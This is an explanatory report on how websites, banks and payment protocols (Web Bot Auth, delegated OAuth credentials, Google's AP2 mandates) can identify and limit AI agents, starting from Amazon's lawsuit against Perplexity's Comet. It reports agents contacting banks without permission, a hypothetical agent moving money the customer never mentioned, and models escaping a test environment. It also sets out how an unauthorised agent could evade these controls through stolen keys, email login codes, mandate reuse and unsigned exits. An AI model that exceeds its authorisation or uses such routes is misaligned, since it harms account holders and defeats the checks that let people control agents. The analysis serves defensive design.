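Amazon says that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, then broke the agreement and disguised Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. This is easy to do, because a browser identifies itself with a line of text that its maker can set freely. Amazon sent a letter in November 2025 demanding that Perplexity stop, and then sued. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* dates the suit to that November, while Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully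 overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* dates it to March 2026, the month of the first ruling. Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop.

Perplexity replied that users have a right to choose their own AI. It also suggested that Amazon sued because agents don't see its advertising.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. To win under that law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

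The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on August 4, 2026. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's servers, because Comet needs a user's direction to use Amazon. The claim against Perplexity was therefore likely to fail, since it required Perplexity to have "accessed" the servers. The court added that a ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a young technology, as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

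Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. That request is the latest reported step. Whether or not the court grants it, the lawsuit continues in the federal court in San Francisco, where Amazon can argue its claims again.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the effect of the ruling as agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". This overstates the ruling, which is preliminary and concerns the federal hacking law and its Californian counterpart. The ruling also leaves Amazon free to try technical blocks or enforce its own terms against customers. In November, Engadget still listed Amazon, Delta and United Airlines among the companies that ban purchases by agents.

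Even so, Amazon has for now lost a way to stop every Comet agent on its site at once. An order against Perplexity would do that, much like revoking a credential that all the agents share. If only the users count as accessing the site, Amazon has to recognise the agents itself or deal with customers one at a time.

The court's reasoning also fits authorised agents much better than unauthorised ones, because it depends on a user who directs the agent. If an agent buys things nobody asked for, it is much less clear that the user is the one accessing the site. An agent with no principal has no user at all, so Amazon could still call its access hacking but would have nobody to sue.

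### Agents inside bank accounts

In October 2026, the news site Axios, citing mostly unnamed sources at large US banks, reported that the banks had found AI agents accessing customers' accounts without the banks' approval. Customers had usually given the agents access. TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* notes that the banks worry less about a rogue AI breaking in than about agents their own customers use. An agent that does what the customer asked has the customer's authorisation, which is the kind that matters for takeover, even if the agent breaks the bank's rules.

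Banks told Axios that some agents had contacted call centres without specific permission, according to Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes an agent that phoned the bank because it considered the call necessary for its task. In the article's hypothetical example of what could go wrong, an agent has to buy something with a card that has reached its limit, so it finds money in another account that the customer never mentioned and moves it.

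The evidence is thin because the coverage retells one report and gives no count of agents. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents on financial platforms, but that figure isn't a measured count. TechRadar's opinion piece *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* points out that the reports establish no financial losses.

The reports show how the two kinds of access get mixed up in practice. Muse can connect to a bank through Plaid, a company that passes financial data between banks and apps. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), users either give Plaid their bank password, which is a shared login, or grant access through the bank's own portal, which is delegation. The article adds that this permission goes against most banks' guidelines, because customers generally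 have to log in themselves. That objection is much easier to understand for the shared password, since a customer who uses the portal does log in at the bank.

In response, several banks have blocked or restricted outside agents, and many want to allow them read-only access. Charles Schwab's chief executive expects a daily report on how many times the firm has blocked an agent. Banks are also preparing to shut down accounts quickly after an incident and restore them afterwards.

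A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell agents apart, and to distinguish agents a customer has authorised from those that have gone rogue. A credential issued to a particular agent would help with the first problem. The second is harder, because the customer's instructions are in a conversation that the bank never sees. The bank can receive the same message whether the customer asked for a $500 transfer or the agent made it on its own initiative.

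### Credentials that identify the agent

Several groups want delegated credentials to carry more information about the agent and its task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard for logging in to one service with an account at another. The design uses three tokens: one identifies the user, one describes the agent, including its capabilities and limits, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do for that user. A service can then check whom the agent is acting for and distinguish the agent's actions from the user's in its logs.

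South and colleagues also propose translating a user's plain-language instructions into rules that a server can enforce. That addresses the bank's harder problem, since the limits would come from the task instead of a general scope such as "payments". The translation is the weak point, because a model could turn "sort out my bills" into a rule that is too broad, and the server would enforce it anyway. The user therefore has to read the resulting rules, even though the agent was meant to reduce how much the user has to read.

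In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper edited by South that makes recommendations but doesn't set a standard. It finds that existing standards work reasonably well for an agent inside one organisation, but that problems arise when an agent works across organisations, runs for a long time without its user or passes part of its task to another agent. If the task is passed on, revoking the first agent's permission should also stop the second, but the second may hold a token from a different company. The paper argues that agents should act visibly on behalf of users rather than impersonate them, and it warns that people who face too many consent screens stop reading them.

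The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, is already widely used. Its specification bases authorisation for remote servers on OAuth. A client must specify which server a token is for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass a client's token on to another service. Otherwise, a malicious weather tool could try using the token it received to access the user's email. The November 2025 revision made it easier for a server to request additional scopes only when a task needs them. Authorisation is still optional in the protocol, and each service decides what its own scopes mean.

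In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents. The paper asked for comments on how to identify agents, delegate authority to them, log their actions and limit the damage from prompt injection. It proposed a practical project based largely on existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, and imposed no requirements.

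Delegated credentials help only at services that require them. Elsewhere, an agent with a user's session cookie can ignore the three tokens described by South and colleagues. To prevent this, websites would have to recognise agents in ordinary sessions and turn them away. Signed web requests are one attempt to make agents recognisable.

### When an agent misuses valid access

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model that dots ran on at launch, because it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization", one of its safety executives said, according to CBS News. In a shared session, little prevents such an agent from exceeding its authorization except the developer's safeguards and the site's requests for fresh proof of identity.

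A delegated credential can limit how much money an agent can misspend. Suppose a token lets an agent spend $200 a day from an account containing $20,000. If the owner gets an alert for each payment and cancels the token the same day, the agent can misspend at most $200. If the owner only reads the statement after 30 days, the agent can misspend up to $6,000. An agent in a shared session could try to move the whole $20,000 on the first day, and only the bank's limits would stop it.

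A basic OAuth scope is often just "payments", with no amount. A 2023 IETF extension lets an app request permission for a specific sum and payee, and signed payment mandates apply a similar idea to shopping. Logs make it possible to trace a payment to an agent afterwards, but like the statement, they depend on people. They shorten the 30 days only if someone reads them.

Scopes limit only what an agent can do with its token, and the agent may have other ways to act. For example, an agent with read-only access to a bank account might phone the bank. If the call centre verifies customers by asking about recent transactions, the agent can find the answers in the account.

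Email is the most important case. Dots can connect to a user's inbox, and many websites send login codes and password-reset links by email. An agent that can read the inbox and use a browser could, in principle, get into accounts that its owner never connected to it. Limiting the agent to reading email doesn't prevent this, because it only has to copy the code or open the link. Permission for one account can therefore help an agent get past the checks on several others, so those checks are far from independent. The reports about banks don't describe any agent getting into accounts this way.

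An agent with no principal can't simply request a delegated credential, because someone has to log in and consent. It would have to trick a user into consenting or steal another agent's credential. A stolen session cookie generally works without the password or two-factor code, because the owner has already supplied both. A plain OAuth token also works for whoever holds it, but only within its scopes. Services can reduce this risk by tying each token to a cryptographic key held by the app, so that a copied token fails without the key. This doesn't help if the intruder controls the machine where the agent runs, because the intruder can use the key there. A personal agent that stays signed in to many accounts makes its machine a more valuable target.

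## Web Bot Auth and the recognition of named agents

Many websites now want to let in some software and block the rest. A shop may welcome an assistant that brings paying customers but want to block a program that copies its prices. A working CAPTCHA would stop both. Web Bot Auth, a set of proposed internet standards, lets a site check who runs a visiting agent instead of whether the visitor is human. The agent's software signs its web requests, and the signature links them to the agent's operator, the company or developer that runs it.

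A site that checks who operates an agent stops different agents than one that checks whether a visitor is human. It may admit an agent that can't pass for a person, because it accepts the operator, and turn away one that solves every CAPTCHA but has no operator it can name.

### Why names and network addresses are poor proof

Web software already gives its name in a line of text called the user-agent string, but any program can use any name. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, identifies this as the core of Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's Comet passed for ordinary Chrome. Using a browser's name can also be innocent, since an agent built on Chrome's open-source code may need to identify itself as Chrome so that pages display properly.

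Network addresses are harder to fake, because the website sends its reply to the address the request came from. Some operators therefore publish lists of the addresses their agents use. But many agents run on rented cloud computers. The cloud company owns those addresses, and nothing firmly connects an address to the customer using it. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

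An operator could instead agree on a password with each website. That works for a few partners but not for the whole web, and changing the password gets harder as more sites hold a copy.

### One signed request

Web Bot Auth relies on public-key signatures. The operator creates signatures with a private key, and anyone can use the linked public key to check them but not to create them.

The main proposal comes from an engineer at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, and one at Google. In the June 2026 draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a request works like this:

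1. The operator creates a key pair. It keeps the private key secret, but the agent's software needs access to it in order to sign requests.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file that normally sits at a standard location on its website. The file can give the dates between which a key is valid. The key in the draft's example is valid for 30 days.
3. The agent's software assembles the parts of the request that the signature will cover. These must include either the website's domain name or the full address of the page. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the public key and a tag that names the protocol. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time no more than 24 hours away.
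4. The software should also add a nonce, a random value that it doesn't repeat while the signature is valid. If someone copies the signed request and sends it again, the site can recognise the nonce and reject the copy. This works only if the site keeps a record of the nonces it has seen.
5. The software signs all of this with the private key and sends the request. It should include the address of the key directory, and the signature must then cover that address too.
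6. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the directory or uses a stored copy. It finds the key that matches the fingerprint, then checks the signature and the times. If they are valid, the site applies whatever policy it has for that operator.

In the September revision, Meunier and Major require the directory's address and leave nonces to the existing general standard for signed web messages. They also note that a signature covering only the domain name works for any page and any action on that site until it expires. It doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually carries the contents of a form, unless the agent's software adds a checksum. Someone who copied the signature from a harmless page view could therefore attach it to an order at the same shop. Encryption limits this to people who can see the request unencrypted, such as an intruder in a company that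 relays it.

### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a certain address signed the parts of the request it covers. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent means well or whether anyone has authorised its request.

*Authenticated vs verified vs authorized* (2026), a guide from Fingerprint, which sells visitor identification, separates three questions a site has to answer: whether the requester controls a valid credential, whether the claim behind it is true (for instance, that the agent comes from OpenAI), and what the agent may do. An agent can pass the first two checks and still move money that its user never mentioned. A signature doesn't solve that problem, which was the harder one for the banks whose customers had connected agents to their accounts.

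The signature doesn't identify the user either. The June draft prohibits keys tied to a specific human and recommends keys that represent a role, a company or an automated service. The September revision drops the formal prohibition but keeps the reason for it, which is that websites could use personal keys to track people. The drawback for the site is that if an operator signs for a million users with one key, the site sees the same name for all of them.

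Meunier and Major state in both drafts that multiple signatures don't in themselves express authorisation, delegation or consent. Suppose that Alice's agent uses a remote browser run by another company, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The site can verify that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it or that Alice agreed to the purchase.

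Some of these limits come from the working group's charter, published on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. The charter covers AI agents that retrieve or interact with content for users, but excludes authenticating those users. It also excludes tracking bots or assigning them reputations, and techniques for telling non-participating bots from clients that aren't bots. The last exclusion matters most for an AI takeover, because an agent acting without permission can leave its requests unsigned.

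### Who signs, and how far the standard has come

The IETF formed the working group on 23 October 2025, according to its *WG Action* (2025). The charter set April 2026 as the date for sending a specification to the IETF's steering group for approval. The working group missed that date. The IETF's record of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September. By then, the group had not sent the steering group the draft, which, like any IETF draft, can still change.

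Akamai, which carries and filters traffic for other firms' websites, supports Web Bot Auth in its bot-control products, according to its *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*. Google is testing the protocol by signing some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages when a user asks for something, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. Google advises websites to keep relying mainly on network addresses and the older checks for now.

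Fingerprint's *Detectable Bots Directory* lists a browser agent from AGI Inc, the cloud browser service Anchor and a crawler from Apify as signed. It also lists Amazon's cloud browser for agents as signed, though Fingerprint has paused its detection of those signatures. The established crawlers Bingbot, Applebot and Amazonbot appear as verified but not signed. Signing still seems to be uncommon, even among bots that identify themselves openly.

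### Whether a signed agent skips the CAPTCHA

When a signed agent visits a website on Akamai's network, Akamai checks the signature and labels the request as coming from a validated bot. The website's owner then chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block it. The site can therefore still show a signed agent a CAPTCHA or block it by name.

There seem to be no public figures on how often websites exempt signed agents from CAPTCHAs. A shop that gains sales from assistants has good reason to exempt them, but a company that bans purchases by agents could use the signature to enforce the ban. An agent operator that expects a ban therefore has little reason to sign. Amazon could have recognised Comet far more easily if Perplexity had signed its requests, which Perplexity presumably did not want while Amazon was trying to keep Comet out.

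It is less clear how a site should treat unsigned requests. Meunier and Major insist that a site that sees no signature has "learned nothing about the sender", since most requests have none. They don't want their standard to become grounds for treating unsigned visitors worse. Google's partial rollout supports their position for now. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Testing New Bot Authorization Standard* warns that a missing signature doesn't mean a bot is rogue, because Google itself doesn't yet sign every request.

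*Bot Management for the Agentic Era*, from the bot-control vendor Akamai, divides bots into "good" or "verified" ones and "bad" or "unverified" ones, and acknowledges that legitimate agents without proper authentication may end up in the second group. On a site that sorts bots this way, an unsigned agent has to pass the site's existing checks for unknown bots, which it may avoid if its operator signs its requests.

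### A fast lane, or a way to trace agents

Web Bot Auth can be read as mainly a way to give automated clients easier access to websites. Daniel Gillmor raised this objection at the working group's meeting in Montréal in November 2025. According to the IETF's minutes (2025), he argued that if websites keep trying to block evasive bots and the bots keep finding ways around them, with or without the standard, its total effect would be a fast lane for well-resourced providers. He also worried that a consumer organisation's bot, used to check what prices an anonymous shopper would see, might be shown different prices if it had to identify itself.

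Others at the meeting had related doubts. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing and to deal with heavy traffic without singling out particular bots. Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care who owns a bot, since she thought identity was a poor proxy for good behaviour. Less than two weeks after the group formed, its chairs acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

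The opposite reading is that signatures make agents traceable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) gives the general case for this, although it isn't about Web Bot Auth. It starts from the fact that an AI agent is not a legal entity, so someone harmed by one needs a person or company to turn to. The paper proposes identity binding, which means authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. For example, an agent's internet phone call could include the identity of whoever controls the agent, which would help against scams. The identity could be available only to authorised parties, for instance for legal action. The paper also proposes certification, which would give some assurance about how an agent behaves.

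Web Bot Auth links a request to a web address, but someone still has to link the address to a person or company. That is easy for a Google address. If the address was set up yesterday, an investigator might have to ask the hosting company for the customer's details, which could be false.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes commercial identity systems that go further by registering every agent and binding it to a verified human or organisation. It contrasts them with a national system in China that hides the identity from every business the agent deals with and reveals it only to a legal authority.

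Traceability could also disadvantage agents that don't sign, because unsigned traffic becomes more suspicious as honest operators start signing. How much more suspicious depends on something the working group has excluded from its task. In an invented example, a site gets 10,000 visits, of which 9,000 are from people, 900 from honest agents and 100 from agents that mean harm. Then 80% of the honest agents start signing.

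| What the site can tell about unsigned visits | Harmful share before signing | Harmful share after |
|---|---|---|
| Which ones come from software | 10% | 36% |
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.1% |

If the site can tell software from people, the harmful share of unsigned agents more than triples, and blocking all of them starts to look reasonable. Otherwise, the harmful agents are still hidden among 9,000 people who don't sign anything, and its operator has learned almost nothing. Models now solve many common CAPTCHAs, so the case for more suspicion depends on device and network signals. Fingerprint also lists "anti-detect" browsers, which are used to run many accounts and are built to defeat those signals.

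### An agent that registers its own key

An agent with no principal can create a key pair in a moment, but it also needs a web address for the public key. The default method requires control of a domain, which usually costs a little money. In the September revision, Meunier and Major also allow a key file at any secure web address. They point out that such an address isn't reserved for the company that runs the host, so in principle an agent could put its file on a free hosting service.

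The agent's signatures would then be valid, but they would help it very little at a site that admits only operators it knows. A site that admits anyone with a valid signature would let the agent in without a person, a company or an identity document. That would be a bad policy, since Meunier and Major say explicitly that a signature doesn't mean the sender is honest.

Blocking works poorly under Web Bot Auth because an agent whose address is banned can abandon it and publish a key somewhere else. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A list of approved operators works much better than a list of banned ones, but approval favours companies that are already well known, as Gillmor feared.

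In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) later proposed an alternative that moves the vetting to an organisation called an anchor, which checks each bot's operator and issues an anonymous credential. The anchor might require proof that a company exists, or a payment of $100. The site learns only that the bot has a credential from that anchor, so it can limit how often each bot visits but can't ban or audit a particular one.

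This could be better or worse than Web Bot Auth for an agent acting without permission. A strict anchor could require a real company before issuing the agent a credential, which is much harder to satisfy than a requirement to publish a key file. Once the agent had a credential, though, sites would find it harder to connect its visits or notice a pattern of misuse. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge this, and add that one bot can collect several credentials if registration is cheap and the standards are low.

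### An agent that steals a key

An agent that uses a private key stolen from an established operator gets the same treatment as the operator's own agents, and anyone who traces its requests will identify the wrong company. The operator may not notice, because requests the thief sends from another computer never pass through its systems. It depends on websites to report anything odd.

Once it does notice, it can remove the key from its directory. The protocol offers nothing faster, and Meunier and Major state that removal doesn't count as revocation. Each site keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its stored copy of the directory. In the draft's example, that copy stays fresh for a day. If sites fetched their copies at random times, the stolen key would keep working for another 12 hours on average and 24 at most. Taking the directory offline doesn't help, since a site must not discard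 its stored copy just because a fetch failed.

Some sites may also check a signature once and then issue a session cookie. Unless the cookie expires with the signature, a thief can keep using the site after the stolen key stops working.

A site that files public keys by fingerprint alone can mistake one operator's agent for another's, even if no key has been stolen. An agent first visits under its own address, so the site stores its key. It then signs a second request with the same key but claims a famous operator's address. The site finds the key, verifies the signature and credits the request to the famous operator, which has no way to detect or stop this. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key together.

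### An agent inside a signed service

An agent that runs in a large company's service does not need its own key, because the service signs its requests. If the agent exceeds its permission, its requests may still carry valid signatures. An intruder could also get valid signatures by opening or stealing an account at a company that rents out signed browsers. The difficult check is then the browser company's sign-up check, and websites that accept the company's signature rely on it.

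The case for traceability is strongest here. When a website's owner notices an agent misbehaving, they know at once which company to contact. That company can stop the agent itself, whereas the owner can only block it from their own site. Finding the right agent takes more work, because the company has to match the website's logs with its own. Until it does, the owner can only tolerate the behaviour or block everyone who uses the service.

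*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes to standardise that step, so that anyone affected by an agent's action could send the responsible company a request that it can quickly trace to a particular run. Its example is the Hugging Face break-in, where Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. The companies investigated separately and made the connection only when their investigations met.

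Signatures would have identified OpenAI in that case only if the attack traffic had been signed. If a service adds signatures at its normal exit to the internet, an agent that finds another way out sends unsigned traffic. A company that wants its agents to stay traceable therefore has to control every route they can take to the internet, which it also has to do to contain them.

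## The Agent Payments Protocol and purchases with no person at checkout

A signed web request can show which company runs an agent, but not whether anyone has approved the purchase the agent is about to make. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol that Google announced in September 2025, is meant to provide evidence of that approval. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay.

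At an ordinary checkout, a person checks the basket and consents by pressing a button to pay. AP2 can move that consent to hours or days before the purchase, when the user knows roughly what they want but not which shop will sell it or at what price. The user approves limits, and other parties have to make sure the agent stays within them.

### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

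- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the basket and its prices, and completes the order.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's means of payment and releases it only for purchases the user has authorised.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment on the merchant's side.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what they are about to authorise and obtains their consent.

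In AP2, an AI model is expected to run the shopping agent and may be used in any other role except the trusted surface. In every role, ordinary deterministic code has to do the checking. This code applies fixed rules, so persuasion has no effect on it.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. This makes AP2 more relevant to the argument from friction, because a limit that holds against an agent hijacked by a web page should mostly also hold against an agent that exceeds its permission on its own.

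The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent pays, to whom and by what means. The credential provider and any card network involved check it. To link the two mandates, the merchant signs the final basket, and both mandates include a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the basket changes. A thief who copies the payment mandate for a pair of shoes therefore can't use it to pay for a laptop.

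### Approving a basket or approving limits

In AP2's direct mode, the user is present at checkout. The agent fills a basket, the merchant signs it, and the trusted surface shows the user the items and the total. If the user approves, the agent receives closed mandates, which authorise only that purchase. A person still checks the purchase, and this check may be stronger than before because the approval applies to an exact basket. According to AP2, an ordinary web checkout can often replace this mode.

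In the autonomous mode, the user signs open mandates, which set limits, and can then leave. When the agent finds a basket within those limits, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. Each open mandate specifies that key, so no other agent can use the mandate. The merchant and the credential provider receive the open and closed mandates together and compare them.

Version 0.1 of AP2 supported only purchases with the user present. It left purchases in the user's absence for later releases, but sketched how an agent might make them using a signed natural-language description of the request. In its example, a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. Code can easily check the price, but not whether the seats are close enough. The merchant would have had to decide that itself or ask the user to come back and choose.

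Version 0.2 added the autonomous mode in April 2026, as Aviv, Gandh and colleagues note in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol. The mode relies on limits that code can check, such as a list of products or a maximum price. The user may still have to step in when a request doesn't fit such limits, because a merchant can require confirmation if it isn't sure what the user wants.

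### An example: running shoes for up to $120

Suppose a user wants running shoes for at most $120 and can wait two days for a good price. The steps in this example follow version 0.2 of the protocol.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable products and shops. The payment mandate sets a maximum of $120, lists the shops that may receive the money and refers to the checkout mandate. Both name the agent's public key and expire after 48 hours.
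2. The trusted surface shows these limits to the user, who approves them. The agent receives the signed mandates, and the user closes the app.
3. The next evening, one of the shops cuts the price of a listed pair to $110. The agent puts the pair in a basket, and the shop signs the basket.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this basket and signs them with its private key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks them and releases a payment token that is valid only for this purchase.
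6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the mandates and has its payment processor collect the money.
7. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

If the cheapest listed pair costs $130, the agent can still write and sign a closed mandate for that price, since its key works for any amount. But the credential provider compares the amount with the $120 limit, refuses to release a token and returns a receipt with an error.

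| Who checks | What they check | $110 pair | $130 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The products and the shop are on the user's lists, and the basket is the one the merchant signed | Passes | Would pass |
| Credential provider, and the card network if involved | The amount, the payee and the means of payment are within the user's limits | Passes | Fails |
| Payment processor | The token belongs to this basket | Passes | Receives no token |

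The merchant would accept the $130 pair because AP2's *Payment Mandate* puts the price limit in the payment mandate. The only limits AP2 defines for an open checkout mandate are on shops and products. Having someone other than the merchant check the price seems sensible, since a shop has little reason to refuse a customer who is paying more than planned.

This separation disappears if one company fills several roles, which AP2 allows. A merchant can act as its own credential provider, and so can the company that runs the shopping agent. If one company fills every role, it checks its own agent's purchases.

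### The agent writes what the user signs

A model writes most of what appears on the consent screen, although no model runs the screen itself. When the user asks for "running shoes", the agent must turn this into a list of product identifiers, often stock codes, because AP2's product limit works by matching identifiers. If the list contains 40 shoes, the user may well approve it unread. The proposal by South and colleagues to turn plain-language instructions into rules has the same weakness.

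Each product on the list also has a title, which is easier for the user to read than the identifier. But according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the merchant compares only the identifiers. If an agent gives the title of a running shoe with the identifier of a hiking boot, the user could approve the shoe and receive the boot, unless the consent screen or the merchant checks for mismatches. The two checkout limits don't cover the delivery address, so by themselves they wouldn't stop an agent from having the correct order delivered somewhere else.

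Developers can fill such gaps by defining new kinds of limit. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a merchant or credential provider to treat any limit its software doesn't recognise as failed. An agent therefore can't escape a limit on delivery addresses by finding a shop with older software. The purchase fails there, or the user has to approve it directly.

A smaller problem is that AP2 is inconsistent about the units of the price limit. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so $120 is 12000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A credential provider that followed the example would read 12000 as $12,000 and approve the $130 shoes. Testing would probably catch this before launch, but the protection still depends on every company reading the specification the same way.

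Aviv and colleagues looked more broadly at how someone could manipulate an agent before the user signs. Product descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents all influence what goes into a mandate, but its signature protects none of them. The researchers conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase matches the user's intent. No complete public deployment was available, so they built their own test system. Their results therefore show what can go wrong with the design, but not how often it does.

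AP2 relies on limits to bound the damage if the agent makes a terrible choice. This works well for one pair of shoes, since the user can lose at most $120. A company that lets an agent buy cloud computing under a $50,000 limit could lose far more. Both maximum losses assume that the agent can't reuse the same open mandate.

### Who stops a second purchase

An open mandate isn't tied to a particular basket. After buying the shoes for $110, an agent could try to use the same mandate to buy more pairs. Ten pairs would cost $1,100, although no single purchase would exceed $120.

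AP2 forbids this, but the ban is addressed to the shopping agent, which must not present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. The security guidance assigns the duty of avoiding overlapping purchases to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which means the model, even though the same guidance treats the model as a potential attacker. The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, which in a technical standard means they are allowed to but don't have to.

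AP2 suggests that developers could have deterministic code inspect each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. The receipts have to be stored where the model can't tamper with them. A confused or hijacked model then can't simply sign twice. But the code is still part of the shopping agent's own software, so it doesn't help if the developer leaves it out or if the agent gains control of the computer that holds the key.

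The payment side is a better place to enforce the ban, since the agent doesn't control it. Strangely, AP2 does require the payment side to track purchases if the user permits repeat ones. The credential provider needs a record of earlier purchases to enforce a limit of one a month, and it must keep a running total of payments if the mandate has a total budget.

As the protocol is written, a mandate to buy shoes every month with a $1,000 budget therefore has a firmer limit on total spending than a mandate to buy a single pair. A developer could probably get the same protection for the single pair by marking the mandate as reusable and setting the maximum number of uses to one, which would require the provider to count uses.

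Aviv and colleagues are stricter than AP2 here. Their security requirements make whoever checks a mandate responsible for preventing unauthorised reuse. They also point out that several agents working together could use one authorisation at the same time. Requiring each agent to wait for a receipt is less useful if ten of them start before the first receipt arrives.

Even a credential provider that counts payments may miss some. If the mandate allows two cards from different providers, each provider sees only the payments it handles, unless they share records. The user's bank has card limits and fraud checks that predate AP2, and these would still keep the agent from buying shoes indefinitely.

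### Passing a purchase to another agent

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents. Under AP2, one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but version 0.2 does not cover this. An open mandate therefore works only with the key it names. If a second agent finds the shoes, the original agent still has to sign the purchase.

The credential provider then sees only the agent that signed, even if the other one made all the decisions. If the original agent shares its private key, the provider can't tell the two apart. The $120 limit applies in either case, but it is harder to tell which agent caused a bad purchase and which developer should fix the problem.

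### Expiry, cancellation and receipts

An expiry time limits the harm from a stolen or badly written mandate even if nobody notices the problem. AP2 recommends the shortest time that lets the agent finish its task. In its sample payment mandate, the permission has a $200 limit and lasts an hour, and the agent signs a $199 purchase 13 seconds after the permission starts.

That sample is not very typical of the purchases people would want an agent to make in their absence. Someone waiting for a price to drop, or for concert tickets to go on sale, may need the mandate to last for days or weeks. Short expiry therefore helps least in the cases where the autonomous mode is most useful. It is also only a recommendation, and the expiry field in the payment mandate is optional.

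If the user finds shoes in a local shop on the first evening, they need a way to cancel the mandate. According to AP2, the shopping agent should let users manage their active mandates, and notifications about autonomous purchases are important for keeping users in control. The protocol doesn't specify how to manage mandates through a separate consent app, so cancelling may depend on the same software that the mandate is supposed to limit. The user can still ask the bank to block the card, which works whatever the agent does.

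Receipts help mostly after the purchase. Whoever accepts or rejects a mandate must return a signed receipt containing the mandate's hash. An investigator can use the mandates and receipts to establish what the user approved and what the agent bought, without relying on the agent's account. This works only if someone keeps the records, and AP2 sets no rules for how long to keep them or how to retrieve them.

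In AP2, the bank, the merchant or the credential provider can also demand a fresh check, such as a one-time code, before the payment goes through. Even in the autonomous mode, where no person has to be at checkout, the user must return to complete the check.

### What mandates do against unauthorised agents

A mandate is much better than a chat instruction at stopping an agent from exceeding its principal's permission, because the credential provider enforces the $120 limit on its own computers.

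But the limit applies only to payments that go through AP2. As with delegated credentials, an agent that also has a signed-in browser session can get around the limit. It could order the $130 pair on a shop's website with a saved card.

An agent with no principal can't create a valid mandate by itself, because the credential provider won't accept a signature it has no reason to trust. An agent that steals an open mandate also needs the private key tied to it, and even with both, it can buy only what the user's limits allow.

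The key used to attest to the user's consent is the more dangerous one. AP2 allows the user to hold a digital credential from an issuer that merchants and credential providers trust, which the consent screen uses to sign. The company that provides the agent can instead run the consent screen and sign mandates with its own key. Users then don't need a credential, but merchants and credential providers have to decide which agent companies to trust.

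Anyone with the company's key can sign mandates for any of its users. AP2 therefore requires the company to keep the key away from its agents and to prevent them from using it without the consent screen. An agent that got around this could create mandates that no user had seen, with any limits, and they would pass the signature checks. The credential provider might still notice an unusual payment.

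The risk is plausible because OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026. No report describes an agent obtaining a mandate-signing key, and a company can protect such a key more tightly than a test environment.

### Mastercard, Visa and the FIDO Alliance

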